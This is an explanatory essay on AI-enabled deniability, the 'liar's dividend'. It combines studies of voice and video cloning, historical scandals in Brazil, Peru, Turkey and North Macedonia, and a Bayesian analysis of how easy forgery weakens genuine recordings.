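# AI-Enabled Deniability and Unaccountable Power

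## The claim and its five premises

AI-enabled deniability is the ability to reject genuine evidence of wrongdoing by saying that artificial intelligence made it. For example, a businessman bribes a minister and records the conversation on the phone in his pocket. When a newspaper publishes the recording, the minister says his voice was cloned.

The worry is that this reply now works, and works best for incumbents, meaning people or parties that hold office and can use its powers. *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), gave the worry its best-known form. But several things must be true before one minister's excuse becomes a way of staying in power. The first question is whether the excuse is technically possible.

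### What voice cloning and video generation can do

Voice-cloning software takes a sample of someone's speech and then reads any text aloud in that voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that the San Francisco company Zyphra gives away, and that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. In training, the model worked from reference clips one to sixty seconds long. On a software measure of how alike two voices are, with a top score of 100, its clones averaged 81.2 against a sample of the real speaker, while two genuine recordings of the same speaker averaged 73.8. The clones' higher score may not mean a closer likeness, because the developers had rewarded the model during training for raising this score. On recordings from everyday settings, the real voices still scored slightly higher than the clones.

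Human listeners are the better test. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used a commercial system to clone the voices of 100 public figures from a single recording each; recordings in the study averaged 11.6 seconds. Listeners then heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. They answered "same" for 59% of pairs with a clone and its real speaker, only 69% of pairs with two real recordings of one speaker, and about 26% of pairs with two different people. In most trials, the listeners could not name the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the original voice well, which would matter more for a minister's colleagues than for most voters.

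Studies that ask people whether a voice is artificial have had mixed results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified an AI voice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners did worse than guessing on the simulated scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), but better than guessing on the commercial clones in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026). None of these results suggests that an ordinary listener could settle the minister's case by ear.

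Video costs more than audio, but not much more. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced Google's model of that name in November. The model generates clips of up to fifteen seconds and costs seven US cents per second at ordinary high definition, or about a dollar for a full clip, according to ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026). The product page for ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* offers a talking video of up to 59 seconds from one photograph and one audio clip. A forger could make the audio clip with a cloned voice, so faking a video of a minister would require only a press photograph and a few seconds of a recorded speech. The separate steps are also merging. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a model that generates picture and sound together, in a voice copied from a short recording.

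Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested viewers on clips of one person speaking in public, such as at a podium or in a studio interview. The viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI clips and 76.0% of the real ones. The clips were five seconds long and silent, and a longer clip with speech would give viewers more flaws to notice. The best AI video generators can evade detection even more often on other material. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers, who could also answer "uncertain", labelled only 40.7% of the crisis footage from the generator Seedance 2.0 as generated.

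Companies do make misuse harder. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, users can make videos with their own voice, but the company is withholding the ability to edit speech in existing videos, and every video carries an invisible watermark. Shykula and colleagues did not use commercial generators for clips of official statements because the platform's terms restricted them. They used open models instead, which anyone with the hardware can run without a company's permission. Each clip took between three and 33 minutes to make on a single data-centre processor.

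### Two kinds of deniability

All this makes the minister's story possible, and a possible story is enough for deniability, even if it is unlikely or false. Deniability is the ability to reject an accusation without anyone being able to show that the denial is a lie.

A denial can also work without being believed. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers a military commander before the International Criminal Court who faces a video of an unlawful order and answers that the audio is a clone. Even if the judges reject the objection, it can delay the trial and force both sides into an expensive dispute between experts. The commander can make the objection in one sentence, but answering it can require the original file, the device that made it and a record of everyone who has handled it since. Establishing where a recording came from and whether anyone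 altered it is called authentication.

The minister and the commander both dispute that the evidence is genuine. Deniability can also come from hiding who ordered an act. Suppose an official pays a firm to flood social media with fabricated clips of a rival. Everyone may agree that the clips exist, and even that they are fakes, but nobody can show who paid. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* discusses this problem when it considers whether victims of deepfakes could sue. It notes that the data attached to a file may not identify its maker, and that a careful distributor can use anonymising software to leave no usable trace. AI probably also helps hide who gave the order by reducing the number of people an operation needs, which leaves fewer who can later talk. The realism of a cloned voice matters much less here than it does for the minister.

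### Where the liar's dividend comes from

Chesney and Citron posted their article in July 2018, when the word "deepfake" still referred mostly to pornography with celebrities' faces pasted in. They widened the term to cover realistic digital forgeries in general. In the narrower sense useful for politics, a deepfake is synthetic audio, images or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which is audio, images, video or text that AI has produced or altered.

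Most of the harms in the article come from fakes that people believe. In the last one listed, the liar's dividend, the lie is a denial of something true. Chesney and Citron saw two ways to make such a denial. An accused person could fabricate a recording that seems to contradict the charge, which they thought risky because somebody might expose the forgery. Or the accused could denounce the authentic recording as a deepfake, which requires no forgery and can work as long as the audience knows forgeries exist.

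This is why *Deep Fakes* expects the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. A listener who has never heard of voice cloning assumes the minister's recording is real, while one who has been warned about deepfakes knows it could be fake but usually can't tell whether it is. The warning therefore makes people doubt genuine recordings as well as forged ones, and the minister can appeal to that doubt.

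Two further steps extend the argument from individual scandals to political regimes. First, people already tend to accept facts that suit them, and knowing that deepfakes exist gives a politician's supporters a respectable excuse to ignore facts that don't. Second, Chesney and Citron argued that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent, which favours the authorities. When they wrote, distrust of the news was growing and people were already using "fake news" to dismiss all kinds of awkward reports. They expected "deep-fake news" to follow.

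The word "educating" is the weak point, because it can mean telling people that fakes exist, which spreads doubt over everything, or teaching them how to check a recording's source, which might leave them readier to trust the genuine ones. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recommend programmes in media and AI literacy but concede that raising awareness can add to uncertainty and distrust. They also made the liar's dividend measurable by asking whether politicians who falsely call a true story fake keep more support after a scandal. In this line of research, the term means the support or impunity that a person gains by falsely calling true evidence fake.

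### False AI claims and other replies

A false AI claim is a statement that AI made or altered a recording which is in fact genuine. It is easy to confuse with several other things a minister might say or do.

An innocent minister would use the same words as a guilty one. The draft of *Deep Fakes* imagined forged videos of public officials taking bribes, and an official who calls such a video a deepfake is telling the truth. Only authenticating the recording can distinguish an honest denial from a dishonest one. Anyone counting false claims that a recording is AI-generated therefore has to know first which recordings were genuine, and the unresolved cases may well be the ones where the tactic worked best.

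Guilty ministers could always say "I did not do it" and ignore a recording, or explain it away by saying the money was a loan or the remark was a joke. The effect of AI is therefore only the benefit they gain from falsely claiming that AI made the recording, beyond what a plain denial would give them. Schiff and colleagues included this comparison in their surveys, which tested claims of misinformation alongside plain denials, apologies and silence.

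Censorship keeps people from hearing the recording and requires power over publishers or platforms, whereas a false claim that the recording is AI-generated lets it circulate but tries to discredit it. Such a claim can also become the legal ground for censorship. Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes partly because prosecutors might enforce it for political ends. Under such a ban, a minister could have a genuine recording taken down as an illegal forgery.

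### The five premises

For cheap forgery to keep people in power, each of the following has to hold.

1. Exposure can cost rulers power. Exposure is the publication of evidence that someone in power has done wrong, and if it rarely costs anyone votes, office or liberty, a denial has nothing to save. Elections are not the only route. Theorists of informational autocracy hold that some rulers survive mainly by persuading the public of their competence, and such rulers would have a reputation to lose even where the voting is unfair. It would count against the premise if officials whose wrongdoing came out on undisputed recordings kept their posts as often as similar officials whom nobody had recorded.

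2. The possibility of forgery makes denial of genuine evidence credible. General doubt is not enough for this. Viewers in the DF26 study failed to recognise about a quarter of the real clips without anyone having denied anything, so the denial has to add something, and for the particular recording in question. The premise would be in trouble if people who had just learned how voice cloning works trusted a genuine recording as much as people who had not. It would also suffer if audiences today accepted "it is a clone" no more readily than earlier audiences accepted "somebody edited the tape".

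3. Denial reduces the penalty. Belief and punishment can come apart: a voter may half believe the minister and still vote for someone else, or be sure of the bribe and not mind. The Schiff, Schiff and Bueno surveys found a gain in support when people read about a scandal, though mostly not when they watched it on video. Courts and parliaments impose penalties too, and there delay alone may be worth having. Evidence against the premise would be that politicians who make false AI claims lose as much support, and face sanctions as often and as soon, as those in similar trouble who deny the act plainly or keep quiet.

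4. Incumbents gain more than challengers. Anyone can call a recording a clone, including an opposition leader with something to hide. If the excuse served both sides equally, politics might become less honest without becoming any harder to win from outside. Incumbents may have friendlier broadcasters and some hold over the police and the forensic laboratories. They are also natural targets for forgers, and for leaks. Two findings would tell against the premise: that false AI claims rescue challengers just as well, or that forged recordings hurt incumbents as much as false denials help them.

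5. The gain lasts. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that an incumbent loses office or faces punishment for wrongdoing, and a minister who survives until a second recording turns up, or until a witness talks, has gained only time. Audiences may also tire of the excuse once enough politicians have used it. The premise would fail if the benefit disappeared when experts authenticated the recording, if it shrank with each new use, or if, years after cloning became cheap, incumbents were losing office over scandals about as often as before.

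## Exposure and denial before generative AI

A denial helps a minister only if exposure would otherwise have forced him from office. Political scientists had good evidence on whether exposure does this long before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In those years, forgers had to cut and join real speech, and several heads of government still dismissed recordings of themselves as forgeries. Judging what AI has added to deniability requires knowing how well those denials worked.

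### Corrupt mayors and their voters

Comparing exposed politicians with unexposed ones is usually misleading, because journalists and prosecutors choose whom to investigate and may pick the ones already in trouble. In Brazil, however, the federal government began choosing municipalities to audit by lottery in 2003, with the press and the political parties watching. It sent ten to fifteen auditors to each municipality to check how the local government had spent federal money, then put a summary of the findings online and sent it to the main media.

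Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared mayors audited before the municipal elections of October 2004 with mayors audited afterwards. Chance alone determined the timing, so mayors whose bad reports appeared after the election show how corrupt mayors exposed before it would have done if voters had not known. The sample was 373 mayors who could run for a second term, 205 audited before the election and 168 after it. For each mayor, Ferraz and Finan counted three kinds of violation: irregular purchasing, diversion of funds and over-invoicing. One town in Bahia, for example, paid five million reais for a road that should have cost about one million, and the contractor gave the mayor's family an apartment.

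On average, publication made little difference. Mayors whose audit reports came out before the vote were re-elected 3.6 percentage points less often, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines mayors with good reports and mayors with bad ones. When reports came out before the vote, about 53% of mayors with no violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three. When reports came out after the vote, the rate stayed close to 40% almost regardless of what the auditors found.

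Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that each additional violation lowered the chance of re-election by seven percentage points. That estimate excludes eleven towns with more than five violations and is statistically significant only at a loose threshold. With those towns included, the estimate falls to 3.8 points and is not statistically significant. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain.

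Much of the effect seems to have depended on radio. Only 27% of the towns had a local AM station, at a time when few Brazilians outside the big cities read newspapers. For a mayor with three violations, the early audit cut the chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in a town with one station, but by less than four in a town without one. A clean report in a town with a station raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 17 points. Stations were not distributed at random, so these towns may have differed in other ways, though the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for literacy, income and population density. Rivals also spread the news. In Viçosa, Alagoas, a challenger showed the audit findings on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

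These mayors could not easily deny the evidence, because it came from professional auditors with no obvious stake in the race and concerned invoices and building sites that others could inspect. The study therefore measures how much exposure harms the accused when they can't easily dispute the evidence, which is the most harm that a successful denial could prevent.

A later and larger project found no such penalty. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of field experiments whose teams agreed on their measures and published their analysis plan before they had any data. The teams gave randomly selected voters factual information about incumbents in the two months before an election. They ran two trials in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, with 24,007 observations in total.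 A seventh trial, planned for India, did not go ahead. Neither bad news nor good news had a statistically reliable effect on support for the incumbent. Support rose by 0.36 points (95% confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51) among voters who learned something worse than they had believed, and by 0.62 points (−1.95 to 3.19) among those who got good news.

Part of the conflict between the two studies comes from how they measure effects. Ferraz and Finan counted elections won and lost, and a few votes can decide a close election. They also found that each further violation cut the winning margin of mayors who ran again by 3.4 percentage points. Fewer than two voters in a hundred switching from the mayor to the main rival would produce that drop, and the Metaketa interval doesn't exclude a shift that small.

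The content differed as well. The trials in Brazil and Mexico dealt with misused or irregular municipal spending. The one in Benin reported how active legislators had been, and one of the Ugandan trials covered candidates' policy positions and experience, neither of which many voters would consider scandalous. The teams also reached people one at a time, by flyer, text message or video, whereas the Brazilian audits were broadcast on the radio and used by rival campaigns. Dunning and colleagues suggest that publicity may matter because it lets voters coordinate. Three of their teams tested this most directly, by giving information in a public setting. Good news then raised support, mostly because of one trial, but bad news still had no clear effect. Publicity therefore remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the difference.

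In these trials, the information did not change what voters thought of the politicians' integrity or effort, and voters who found its source credible reacted no differently from other voters. Exposure failed without any politician having to call the evidence false.

### Peru, 2000: the bribe on video

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, knew that he had most to fear from exposure on television. He bribed judges, opposition politicians and the owners of newspapers and television channels. He kept their receipts and filmed the meetings as insurance against anyone who might turn on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare the bribes. Each month, he paid less than $300,000 in all to the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress, perhaps $250,000 to judges (a total that includes some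 guesswork), and more than $3 million to television channels. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month and in return let him review each day's news before it aired.

McMillan and Zoido offer two reasons for the difference. First, Montesinos could choose among many corruptible politicians and judges and needed only enough of them to win a vote, but a single popular channel he had not bought could harm him, so every owner could demand more money. Second, people who suspect their government of wrongdoing usually act only if they expect others to act too, and a television broadcast lets every viewer know that the others have seen the same thing. This would also explain why Brazilian radio had an effect that private flyers did not.

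The prices Montesinos paid are indirect evidence that rulers can lose power through exposure. He was buying favourable election coverage as well as silence, but he would hardly have paid ten times as much for television as for a majority in Congress if he had thought exposure was harmless.

One small cable outlet, Channel N, stayed out of the arrangement. In September 2000, the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera obtained one of the videotapes and played it at a press conference. Fujimori had won a third term three and a half months earlier, in an election widely regarded as rigged. The tape showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to change sides. Montesinos ordered the channel owners to play the story down. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the bribed channels eventually showed it too, perhaps because too many people already knew about it.

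Kouri went on television to say that the money was a personal loan, disputing its purpose but not the tape's authenticity. It is hard to see how he could have called the tape a forgery, since the footage came from Montesinos's own camera and a fake would have required actors who looked and sounded exactly like two well-known men.

The tape exposed how Fujimori had gained his majority in Congress. His party had won 51 of the 120 seats, and Montesinos had paid twelve other members to switch sides. After the broadcast Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who threatened in return to "set the prairie on fire", presumably by releasing more tapes. Both men fled the country. Fujimori faxed his resignation from Japan in November, but Congress, by then under opposition leadership, rejected it and dismissed him as morally unfit. The disputed election had already weakened him, so the tape may only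 have hastened his fall. Still, his regime had survived years of printed criticism, and it collapsed within about ten weeks of the broadcast.

### Turkey, 2014: "a shameless montage"

In December 2013 Turkish police raided the homes of people close to the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, and found shoeboxes full of cash in the home of a state bank's director. On 24 February 2014 someone posted recordings of five telephone conversations on YouTube, apparently between Erdoğan and his son Bilal. In the calls, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Erdogan disputes recording linking him to Turkey's corruption probe*, the father appears to warn his son of the raids and ask him to reduce the cash in the family home to "zero". In a later call the son seems to say that 30 million euros remain. The audio drew more than two million views within about a day, according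 to the Los Angeles Times' *Turkish Prime Minister Erdogan denounces ‘vile attack’ against him* (2014).

Erdoğan called the recording "a shameless montage" and promised legal action. In the same statement he complained that his enemies were listening even to the state's encrypted telephones. Tapped calls might have given forgers the real speech they needed for a montage. But by complaining about the tapping, Erdoğan also conceded that someone had been recording his calls, which is how a genuine recording would have been made. The government blamed police and judicial officials who followed the cleric Fethullah Gülen, a former ally. This gave its supporters a reason to be angry about the leak whether or not they believed the denial.

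Experts then disagreed over whether the recording was real, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Montage wars over leaked voice recordings incriminating PM and son of corruption* recounted. A coordinator at the state broadcaster called it "a cheap montage" with the original voices still audible underneath. Joshua Marpet, an American analyst, found consistent sound levels and no sign of editing within the individual calls, and said that if they were forged, the forgery was better than any he had seen. According to the Miami Herald, the only apparent edit was that the five calls had been joined together. The newspaper also reported that the government had sacked two senior people at its scientific agency, which was responsible for the security of encrypted telephones, and it treated the sackings as a further sign that the calls were real.

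The same agency, TÜBİTAK, later issued the official verdict. Its examiners plotted the sound's frequencies over time and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Leaked graft recordings on Erdoğan ‘montage,’ says expert report*, took the many "bulges" they found as evidence that someone had assembled the recording from several others. TÜBİTAK was not an independent judge, since it answered to the accused man's government and had just lost two senior officials. Outside experts had other difficulties. *Report regarding digital audio analysis* (Grigoras and Smith, 2014) was based on a file downloaded from YouTube, three days after the leak. According to MEMRI, an institute that monitors Middle Eastern media, the opposition leader's lawyer gave a court an expert report that found seven recordings authentic, including the five calls, but this was years later, too late to affect the vote.

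Erdoğan's party won the local elections on 30 March, five weeks after the leak, and voters elected him president in August. Nothing shows that the montage claim moved many votes. In an essay on openDemocracy, Alyanak argued that Turks believed what they wanted to believe about the recordings, in which case the denial mostly served people who had already decided to stay loyal. Besides issuing denials, the government tightened its control of the courts and the internet within days of the leak, and it blocked Twitter and then YouTube in the last ten days before the local elections. Prosecutors dropped the corruption case in October.

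### North Macedonia, 2015: thirty-eight batches of calls

In February 2015 Zoran Zaev, leader of the opposition Social Democrats in Macedonia (now North Macedonia), began publishing intercepted phone conversations that he called "bombs". His party had released 38 batches by June. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2016* (2016) says they apparently revealed senior officials' direct involvement in corruption and other crimes. Nikola Gruevski, prime minister since 2006, called the material fabricated and accused Zaev of working with a foreign intelligence service.

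The quantity of calls made a claim of forgery hard to sustain. According to Privacy International's *Macedonia*, the calls seemed to show that someone had unlawfully monitored around 20,000 people, including journalists, lawyers, business people and members of the government. Many of them could compare a published conversation with their own memory of it. The accusation of foreign meddling held up better because it did not depend on the calls being fake. A taxi driver in the capital, Skopje, told Privacy International that America had done it to stop a Russian gas pipeline, but he did not say whether the conversations had taken place.

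No domestic institution had the standing to settle the matter, so the European Commission recruited independent legal experts under Reinhard Priebe, a former Commission official, to analyse the situation quickly and recommend what to do. This Senior Experts' Group published *The former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2015) on 8 June, four months after the first release. The report was a legal analysis rather than a laboratory test of each file, but the experts wrote of systemic problems that the calls had "revealed or confirmed". After that, Gruevski's claim of fabrication carried little weight with the European officials whose approval his country needed to join the Union.

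That summer European mediators brokered an agreement under which Gruevski would step down before early elections and a special prosecutor would take over the recordings. By October the prosecutor was regularly telling the public what steps she had taken, and people with relevant information were contacting her, according to Network 23 (2015), a group of Macedonian organisations that monitored judicial reform. Gruevski resigned in January 2016.

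His voters did not desert him in the same way. In the delayed election of December 2016, almost two years after the first "bomb", his party still finished first, with 51 seats to the Social Democrats' 49. Zaev became prime minister in May 2017 only because an ethnic Albanian party that had governed with Gruevski changed sides. In 2018 a court sentenced Gruevski to two years in prison over the purchase of a luxury car, and he fled to Hungary. Institutions were slower to change. When the Senior Experts' Group (2017) reassessed the country in September 2017, it was still urging the authorities to carry out its recommendations without delay.

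### Brazil, 2017: two hundred and ninety-four gaps

The most detailed test of a denial comes from Brazil, where police examiners checked one almost second by second. On the night of 7 March 2017 Joesley Batista, an owner of the meatpacking company JBS, visited President Michel Temer with a recorder hidden in his clothes. He gave the recording to prosecutors as part of a plea bargain, and Brazilian media released it in May. In the passage that caused the most trouble, Batista says he is on good terms with "Eduardo". Temer answers "Tem que manter isso, viu?" ("You have to keep that up, see?"), and a moment later Batista says "every month". Prosecutors took this to be about Eduardo Cunha, a jailed former speaker of the lower house, and argued that Temer was approving payments for Cunha's silence.

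Temer's defence changed within a week. The president and his aides listened to the recording on 18 May and concluded that its contents did not incriminate him (Brandão, 2017, *Temer says his taped talk with meatpacker owner does not implicate him*). By 22 May his lawyers were disputing the recording's reliability. Ricardo Molina, an audio examiner they had hired, called it full of gaps and "useless as evidence" (Brandão, 2017, *Expert hired by Temer says recording is "useless as evidence"*). He said he could not tell whether anyone had cut the recording, and that the court should therefore exclude it.

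This is a clear case of deniability without AI. The defence had only to point to a real defect and say that nobody could rule out a sinister cause. The lawyers had asked the Supreme Court to suspend the investigation, but they withdrew the request after Molina's findings. One of them, Gustavo Guedes, told reporters that the recording was the only evidence against the president and was useless, according to MercoPress (2017). Experts consulted by newspapers added to the confusion, with one counting 50 edits in the file and another counting 14 "fragmentations".

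The Federal Police examiners Reis and Andrade (2017), in *Laudo de Perícia Criminal Federal*, found 294 gaps, far more than either of them, but no sign of tampering. They had asked for the recorder itself, and their tests showed that it stopped recording when the sound around it fell below a certain level. Most of the gaps came in the quieter part of the file, where the device would be expected to cut out.

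As a second check, the examiners took the news radio heard in a car at the start and end of the recording and matched it to the station's archive. This dated the events to between 22:31 and 23:16 on 7 March, a span of 45 minutes. The file was about six minutes and 21 seconds shorter, an average of 1.3 seconds for each of its 294 gaps, which is typical of a sound-activated recorder. Anyone who had cut out an innocent explanation would have had to hide that cut among hundreds of automatic ones.

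Authenticating the recording did not settle what Temer had meant. Much of what he said was hard to make out, and there were gaps on both sides of the disputed sentence. The examiners recovered some words that earlier listeners had missed. According to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, these included Temer's "Muito bem" ("Very good") just after Batista mentioned Eduardo. The police report is dated 23 June, about five weeks after the recording became public. Temer's own lawyers had asked for the examination, so they were in a weak position to object to its result.

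Three days later the prosecutor-general charged Temer with corruption. The charge relied on more than the recording, contrary to what Guedes had said. According to the rapporteur Zveiter's summary for a committee of the lower house, the charge alleged that Temer had received about 500,000 reais from Batista through an aide, Rodrigo Rocha Loures, and the police had filmed Rocha Loures carrying a suitcase with that amount.

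Under the constitution, however, a president can stand trial only if two-thirds of the lower house agrees, and the argument over the recording continued there. In a committee debate on 13 July (Câmara dos Deputados, 2017), one member said that the charge rested on the police transcript and the claim that Temer had chosen Rocha Loures as his go-between, and noted that the defence questioned the police report. Politicians could still use doubts about the recording even though the examination had removed most of the technical basis for them.

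On 2 August, 227 members voted to let the trial proceed and 263 voted against; 342 votes in favour were needed. A second set of charges was read out in the chamber in September (Câmara dos Deputados, 2017) and failed in October. Temer, whose approval ratings had fallen to single digits, served out his term. In 2019 a federal judge acquitted him of obstructing justice.

### Who decided the outcomes

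Public belief did not decide these cases. Temer and Gruevski both depended on people who had their own reasons for keeping or dropping them. Temer was deeply unpopular and had lost the technical argument, but he stayed in office because his allies in Congress had posts and budget money to lose. Gruevski's party could still win the most seats, but he had to go because his government depended on a coalition partner and on European officials who could hold up the country's entry into the European Union. In Peru, the leader had bought his majority, and it lasted only as long as its members expected him to survive. Erdoğan had his own parliamentary majority and a growing hold on the police and the courts, so he had no coalition partner who could leave, and no prosecutor could continue the case.

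Voters still matter in this account, because allies and rivals watch what voters do. The mayors Ferraz and Finan studied faced voters directly, in small towns where a shift of a few votes could remove them. Rulers who survive mainly by persuading the public that they are competent may also lose allies once the public stops believing it. But a national leader usually has several ways to stay in office after a damaging recording, and persuading people that the recording is fake is only one of them.

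These cases are imperfect tests of exposure because recordings of leaders seldom leak by accident. Batista was trading his for leniency, the Turkish government blamed a former ally for the leak, and whoever took the Kouri tape from Montesinos's office must have had access to it. A leak is often a sign that people near the ruler have already turned against him, so some of the damage that follows may come from the split rather than the recording. The Brazilian audits avoid this problem because a lottery chose the targets. They are the strongest evidence for the first premise, although they concern mayors and invoices rather than recordings of presidents.

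The evidence supports a limited version of the premise. Rulers can lose power through exposure when the news reaches the public openly and someone is able and willing to act on it. A fact passed privately to individual voters may have no effect, and a recording heard by the whole country may fail to remove a president whose allies stay united.

### How much deniability existed without AI

Leaders did not need voice cloning to dispute incriminating recordings. Erdoğan and Gruevski called recordings of themselves fabricated, and Temer's team argued that nobody could rule out editing. Their opponents never fully settled the dispute. Four famous cases can't show how often such denials succeeded, because a denial that ended a story immediately would probably not have produced a famous case. They do show that the excuse was available and that it could persist after a careful forensic examination.

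It was a weaker excuse than "AI made it", though, because saying that somebody had edited a tape meant accepting that the voice was real. The accused then had to say where the forger got the words, and examiners could look for the joins. By complaining about tapped telephones, Erdoğan offered a source for the words but admitted that his calls had been open to interception. In Brazil, the examiners had the device and could explain every class of gap in the file. The excuse was harder still to make about video, and Kouri did not try it. An official who blames AI does not have to account for an original conversation or for joins, and can make the same claim about video.

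In these cases, then, the baseline for deniability was fairly high for audio and close to zero for clear video. It is easier to show that leaders used this kind of deniability than that they benefited from it, and there is no good evidence in any of the three disputed cases that the denial itself kept the leader in office. If AI has made a difference, it should be most visible where earlier denials were weakest: on video, on recordings without a traceable original, and among allies or voters who would have abandoned the leader if they had been sure the recording was real.

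## How the possibility of forgery weakens a genuine recording

Allies and voters who would abandon the minister if the recording were real have to judge how likely that is. They usually can't tell by ear, and at first no expert has examined the file. Some will believe whatever suits them, but even a careful listener with no stake in the minister's survival should discount the recording a little, because recordings have become easy to forge. How much she should discount it depends on a few quantities that can be written down.

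### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The new odds of guilt are the odds before the evidence arrived, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the person is guilty than if he is innocent. A recording that is equally likely to turn up either way should not change anyone's belief about his guilt, however bad it sounds.

Suppose that one in five officials in the minister's position takes bribes, so that the chance of his guilt is 20% before anyone hears a recording. If an official is guilty, a genuine recording of him comes out with probability 0.10. If he is innocent, a convincing forgery of him comes out with probability f. Once a recording has appeared, the chance that its subject is guilty is

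0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8f)

Here 0.02 is the share of all officials who are guilty and appear on a genuine recording (10% of the 20% who are guilty), and 0.8f is the share who are innocent and appear on a forged one. The numbers are invented for illustration. Among 10,000 officials, 2,000 are guilty, and genuine recordings of 200 of them come out, while 8,000f innocent officials appear on forged ones.

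| f | Guilty, on genuine recordings | Innocent, on forgeries | Chance of guilt given a recording | The same, with a suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 8 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 80 | 71% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 400 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 71% |

If forgers frame one innocent official in a thousand, the listener can more or less ignore the risk that the recording is fake. If they frame one in twenty, two out of three recordings are fake, so the minister is probably innocent, although the recording still makes his guilt more likely than it was before. If they frame one in ten, she learns nothing from the recording about whether he is guilty.

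Only the ratio between the two rates matters, and the spread of phones has probably raised the rate at which genuine recordings expose guilty officials. If that rate were 30% instead of 10%, the chance of guilt at f = 0.05 would be 60% rather than 33%.

In the last column, investigators also find a payment to the minister of a kind that is ten times likelier if he is guilty. This raises the probability of guilt from 33% to about 83%. The payment alone would give 71%, so even a doubtful recording strengthens a case that has other support. The calculation works only if the payment and the recording are independent. A forger who had heard about the payment could write a script to match it, and the match would then prove very little. In Brazil, the police themselves filmed Temer's aide with the suitcase, so that evidence did not depend on Batista's honesty.

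The listener's prior belief also matters. With f at 0.01, someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the minister was guilty should end up at 34%, and someone who started at 50% should end up at 91%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same recording, so a public can stay divided over a scandal without partisan reasoning.

The example simplifies in several ways. Forgers may frame guilty officials too. If they frame guilty and innocent officials at the same rate, the 33% becomes 42%, because the target of a fake can still be corrupt. Forgers may also prefer ministers whom the public already suspects, or whose fall would be useful to somebody, which would make f higher for those ministers than for the average official. The example assumes that a genuine recording proves guilt, which the Temer recording did not. It also treats a forgery as either convincing or not. Sorell (2022),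 in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argued that whether people believe a visual fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality.

The effect of this doubt depends on how sure the audience needs to be. A voter who would abandon the minister if guilt were more likely than innocence would no longer do so once f passed 0.025. A court that required 95% certainty and had only the recording as evidence could not convict once f passed about 0.0013. In principle, easy forgery should therefore weaken a recording in court well before it weakens the same recording with voters, although courts can also call for other evidence.

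### Detectors and signatures

Software can sometimes detect fakes better than a listener can. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, used Bayes' rule to calculate how much to trust a clip that has passed a detector. Suppose that 30 of every 100 political recordings in circulation are synthetic. A detector that catches 70% of the fakes misses nine. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 70 genuine recordings, it passes 66.5 of them. A clip that passes is therefore genuine about 88% of the time. If the detector caught 90% of fakes, that figure would rise to 96%.

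Darapaneni and colleagues then added provenance data, which is signed information attached to a file that records its origin and edits, and assumed that forgers cannot fake it. If 90% of genuine recordings carry such a signature, unsigned genuine recordings become scarce, and an unsigned clip that passes the better detector is genuine only 69% of the time. Darapaneni and colleagues think signing is supposed to work this way, because a missing signature becomes a warning. But it could also cast doubt on genuine leaks. An aide who secretly records a minister may remove the signature because she fears it will identify her phone, and her recording will look more suspicious as more people sign theirs.

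Detectors may not stay this accurate. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), an article in the George Washington Law Review, argues that forgers can use each new detector to train a better generator. It predicts forgeries that nobody can tell from authentic recordings by examining their content. The detector would then be useless. In the example where 30 of every 100 recordings are synthetic, a clip would have a 70% chance of being genuine whether or not it had passed.

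*Deepest Fakes* argues that authentication would then become circular, because proving the recording genuine would mean proving the event it was supposed to prove. This seems too strong for most scandals, because evidence can make an event more likely without proving it. The suspicious payment makes the bribe more likely, which makes the recording more likely to be real.

### What the minister's denial adds

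Suppose the minister now says that AI made the recording. An innocent minister would say this, and so would a guilty one if the denial carried no penalty. The denial is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the chance of guilt, which remains 96%, 71% or 33%, depending on f. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they carry no penalty and commit the speaker to nothing. The rate of convincing forgeries weakens the recording, and would weaken it just as much if the minister stayed silent.

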